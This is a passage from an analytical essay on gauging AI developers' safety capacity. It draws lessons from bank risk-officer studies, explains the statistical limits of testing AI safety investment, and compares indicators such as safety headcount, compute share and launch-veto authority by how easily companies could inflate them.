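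The two bank studies are easier to reconcile than they seem because they measured different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and well paid the officer was. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished strong banks from weak ones. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also counted only officers with "risk" in their title, while Ellul and Yerramilli also included some chief credit officers and compliance officers.

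Risk officers may sometimes do harm. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that risk officers encouraged banks to buy new and untested derivatives. In the American Sociological Association's announcement of the study, Pernell says these officers "rebranded themselves" as people who could help the bank make money by operating closer to its risk limits. Other managers may also have become less careful once somebody else was responsible for risk. A safety lead at an AI company could do similar harm by helping product teams get models just under a danger threshold.

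Other studies have mixed results. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in the crisis, but Hines and Peters concluded that voluntary risk committees were largely symbolic (both cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues). *Risk governance*, a later study of American banks, found that boards' practices for deciding how much risk to accept were strongly associated with performance and tail risk.

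The evidence from banks gives some support for measuring how much power a safety lead has, but very little for checking whether a company has a safety lead. It also suggests that posts a company is required to create may achieve less than posts it creates by choice.

### Why AI developers are harder to study

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether developers that put more resources into safety get safer models. The closest work, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that they do. It calculates that moving compute from customers to safety early on could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Those results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

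A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows where the assumption comes from. It takes a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a stricter safety regime would leave a 40% chance of catastrophe, and represents that regime as a 12-month pause. At full speed, the chance in the same scenario is 75%. The paper then works out how productive safety research would have to be:

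cumulative hazard = −ln(1 − probability of catastrophe)

By this formula, 75% corresponds to a hazard of 1.39 and 40% to 0.51. A year of safety work must therefore remove about 63% of the hazard, which implies a rate of about 8.3% a month. The arithmetic is sound, but the 8.3% comes only from two people's guesses about catastrophe, so it is not evidence that safety research works that well.

The small number of frontier developers would limit any real test. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to be about 0.23 in a sample of 72 independent companies, but it would have to be about 0.67 among the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. Nine companies are also too few to adjust for size, age and type of product. Such adjustments mattered in the bank study, where the unadjusted correlation between the bank index and tail risk was not significant.

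Severe outcomes are too rare to show much about whether safety capacity makes systems safer. Suppose each of nine developers has a 2% chance of a catastrophic incident each year, and doubling safety capacity would halve it. Over five years, the chance of no catastrophe at any of them is 40% with the original capacity and 64% with twice as much. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the extra capacity had worked. Banks avoid this problem because their share prices reflect good and bad days all year, but AI developers have no comparable daily measure of safety.

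More common incidents are easier to count, but the counts are harder to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper calls these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and laws require only serious cases to be reported. It also presents the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than they can check it. That may be true, but the counts would also rise if more people used AI or if reporting improved.

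Differences in openness can even make safety work look harmful. Suppose a careless company has 40 serious failures and discloses 10, while a careful company with more safety staff has 20 and discloses 18. A researcher who compared disclosed incidents with safety staffing would conclude that hiring more safety staff makes systems more dangerous.

Definitions also change during the period a researcher would study. The bank study could rely on filings that follow legal rules, but AI developers rename and merge their safety teams from one year to the next. If a company relabels an existing team as a safety team just before its incident rate falls, safety hiring will appear to have reduced incidents even though no hiring took place.

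Testing one company at a time would be more promising. An embedded evaluator could hide 100 known problems among the records that a company's monitoring team checks. If the team caught 80 before a large staff cut and 55 after it, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator would still have to check that the company had not changed its monitoring software at the same time. This method would work for monitoring and some safeguards, but not for alignment research that might take years to produce results.

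### Comparing the five indicators

Until such tests exist, choosing between the indicators requires judgement. The table rates each one on how directly it relates to safety and how easily a company could make it look better than it is.

| Indicator | Bearing on safety | Ease of gaming | Likely method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Fairly direct for testing and review, less so where agents do the work | Easy | Rename a team or hire junior staff |
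| Compute share | Direct for automated monitoring, weak for cheap research | Fairly easy without an audit | Count dual-purpose work as safety |
| Budget | Indirect, since the money still has to buy useful work | Easy | Announce pledges or value compute at the selling price |
| Authority | Very direct when a dangerous model is ready to launch | Easy on paper, hard in practice | Give a veto to someone who will never use it |
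| Attrition | Indirect, but useful as a warning | Harder | Move people to other teams before they resign |

The authority to delay a launch deserves more weight than it usually gets, because testers achieve little if nobody has it. The bank studies also suggest checking the officer's rank and pay as well as the title, and how often the board's risk committee meets. Records of launches that changed after a safety review would be even better evidence, because a company can't produce many of them without accepting real delays.

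Headcount and compute are most useful for spotting large falls. A company that wants to impress outsiders has many ways to inflate either number but little reason to understate it. If its own figures show that it has lost half its safety staff, outsiders can usually believe them, though they should first check whether the company has only changed whom it counts as safety staff.

Attrition is harder to manipulate because people who leave can contradict the company. But a low rate isn't always reassuring, because once everyone willing to object has left, the remaining staff may stay for years.
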